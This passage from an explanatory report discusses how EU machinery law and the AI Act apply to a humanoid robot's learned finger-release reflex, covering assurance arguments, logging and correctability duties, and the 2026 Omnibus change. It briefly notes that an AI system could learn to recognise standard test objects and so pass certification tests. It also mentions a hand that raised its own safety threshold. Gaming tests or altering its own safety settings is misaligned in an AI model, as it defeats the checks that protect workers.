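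Locherer and colleagues find that notified bodies have no accepted method for assessing AI safety components, whichever route the maker chooses, and they warn of a possible shortage of qualified bodies. They also point out that an AI system could learn to recognise the objects in standard test catalogues, such as a black cylinder that stands in for a person. A release reflex could similarly learn the feel of a standard dummy finger. They suggest that assessors use realistic test data that the developers have never seen.

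Their main proposal is an assurance argument, which divides one large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For the release reflex, the large claim might be "the hand frees a trapped finger before it causes injury". It could rest on four smaller claims:

1. The sensor reports the squeeze correctly, as calibration against known forces shows.
2. The network orders a release within its time limit, as trials and, where possible, a proof show.
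3. The chip behaves like the network that engineers tested, as a final test of each unit shows.
4. The motor opens the hand in time, even with a worn gearbox.

An assessor can then challenge each claim separately. After the sale, the maker keeps checking whether the claims still hold. For example, several missed releases in a row would show that the second claim had failed, and the engineers would return to the design. Locherer and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and compact networks, which favours small reflex networks. But neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions assurance arguments, so a maker cannot be sure that an assessor will accept one.

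### Movement space, records and correction

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the technical duties. Three of them apply to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software and keep them for one year.
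- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

A reflex that pulls the hand back 30 mm takes it off the planned path, so the maker has to include that movement in the defined space. A guard can then enforce the space's outer boundary.

The recording duty requires little storage. By the earlier estimate, a hand that makes 500 reflexes a day produces 100 MB of records, or about 37 GB a year. But the law does not specify what counts as a decision, so a log that leaves out missed reflexes might still comply. The data may be used only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. This clause gives an injured worker no right to see them.

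A reflex is too fast to correct while it happens, so the third duty probably means that people must be able to change a threshold, switch the reflex off or install a tested update between reflexes. The Regulation also treats emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards, so the maker cannot rely on a stop button instead of proving that the reflex is safe.

For all control systems, including those that learn, the maker must also set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. This would rule out the hand described earlier, which gradually raised its own release point from 4.5 to 9 newtons, but would still allow learning within limits that the maker has shown to be safe.

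### Why the EU moved the AI rules for machines

Before the Omnibus, the robot would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, almost none of the high-risk requirements now apply directly to machines.

Instead, the Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the law allows it to adopt. The requirements must cover areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act.

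Supporters want to avoid duplication. In Plasticportal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machine builders' association calls for an end to "burdensome double regulation". EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks, expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that makers will no longer need two separate assessments, but says this depends on what the Commission puts in the delegated act.

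Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a worker and leaves no record of why. It also argues that standards cannot replace legal duties.

The gap exists but is smaller than the article suggests. Annex III already requires records of safety decisions, at least for self-evolving systems, though it has no comparable requirement for the quality of training data. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028, so the rules for machines need not come later than those if the Commission acts on time. If it is late, the AI Act will no longer apply to machines as a fallback.

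The dispute over frozen networks also affects whether the new AI requirements apply. Locherer and colleagues explain that a safety component counts as high-risk only if the law for its product requires an outside assessment. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, a frozen release reflex could therefore be exempt from both those requirements and assessment by a notified body.

### The United States and artificial limbs

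The United States does not require a comparable outside check before a factory robot goes on sale. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and makers largely follow voluntary standards, including a national version of ISO 10218. The company could sell its humanoid there without having the reflex certified, although a customer or an insurer might still demand evidence.

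If the company sold the same hand as an artificial limb, it would have to follow medical-device law. The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A, so the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to them directly.

Learning after the first assessment is a particular problem for these devices. Under the AI Act, a maker can avoid a new assessment for future changes by describing them in the first one. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* points out that the EU's medical-device rules contain no such exemption. If a limb's risk class requires assessment by a notified body, a hand that adapts its grip to the wearer every day might need repeated reviews. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for specified changes in advance, which seems more practical for a limb that adapts within tight limits.

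### Each duty and the evidence for it

The table assumes that the humanoid's release reflex is a frozen network on a digital chip and that the broad reading of "self-evolving" applies.

| Duty | Evidence a maker could offer today | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Tests and component failure data for a separate guard on force, speed and travel | A guard that can tell a needed release from a needless one |
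| Prevent hazards from errors in the control logic | 3,000 trapped-finger trials without a miss; for a very small network, a proof covering one control cycle | A proof that includes the motor and real contact |
| Keep held objects from falling | A long count of needless releases; trials in which the robot puts its load down before letting go | A way to free a finger at once without dropping the load |
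| Prevent dangerous changes to settings | Frozen weights, checksums and regular checks against a known force | Early warning of sensor wear between checks |
| Record safety decisions for one year | Sensor signals, commands and software version for every reflex | An agreed format and a reliable record of missed reflexes |
| Remain correctable at all times | A demonstration that staff can change the threshold, switch the reflex off or load a tested version | Any means of correcting a reflex in progress |
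| Pass an outside assessment | An assurance argument, with the robot available for unseen tests | An assessment method that notified bodies accept |
| Reach the required performance level (ISO 13849) | Failure data for the sensor, chip and motor cut-off | A failure rate for wrong decisions by a working network |
| Stay upright during a stop (ISO 25785-1, draft) | Repeated stop tests on the real robot | A final standard and a failure rate for the balancing software |
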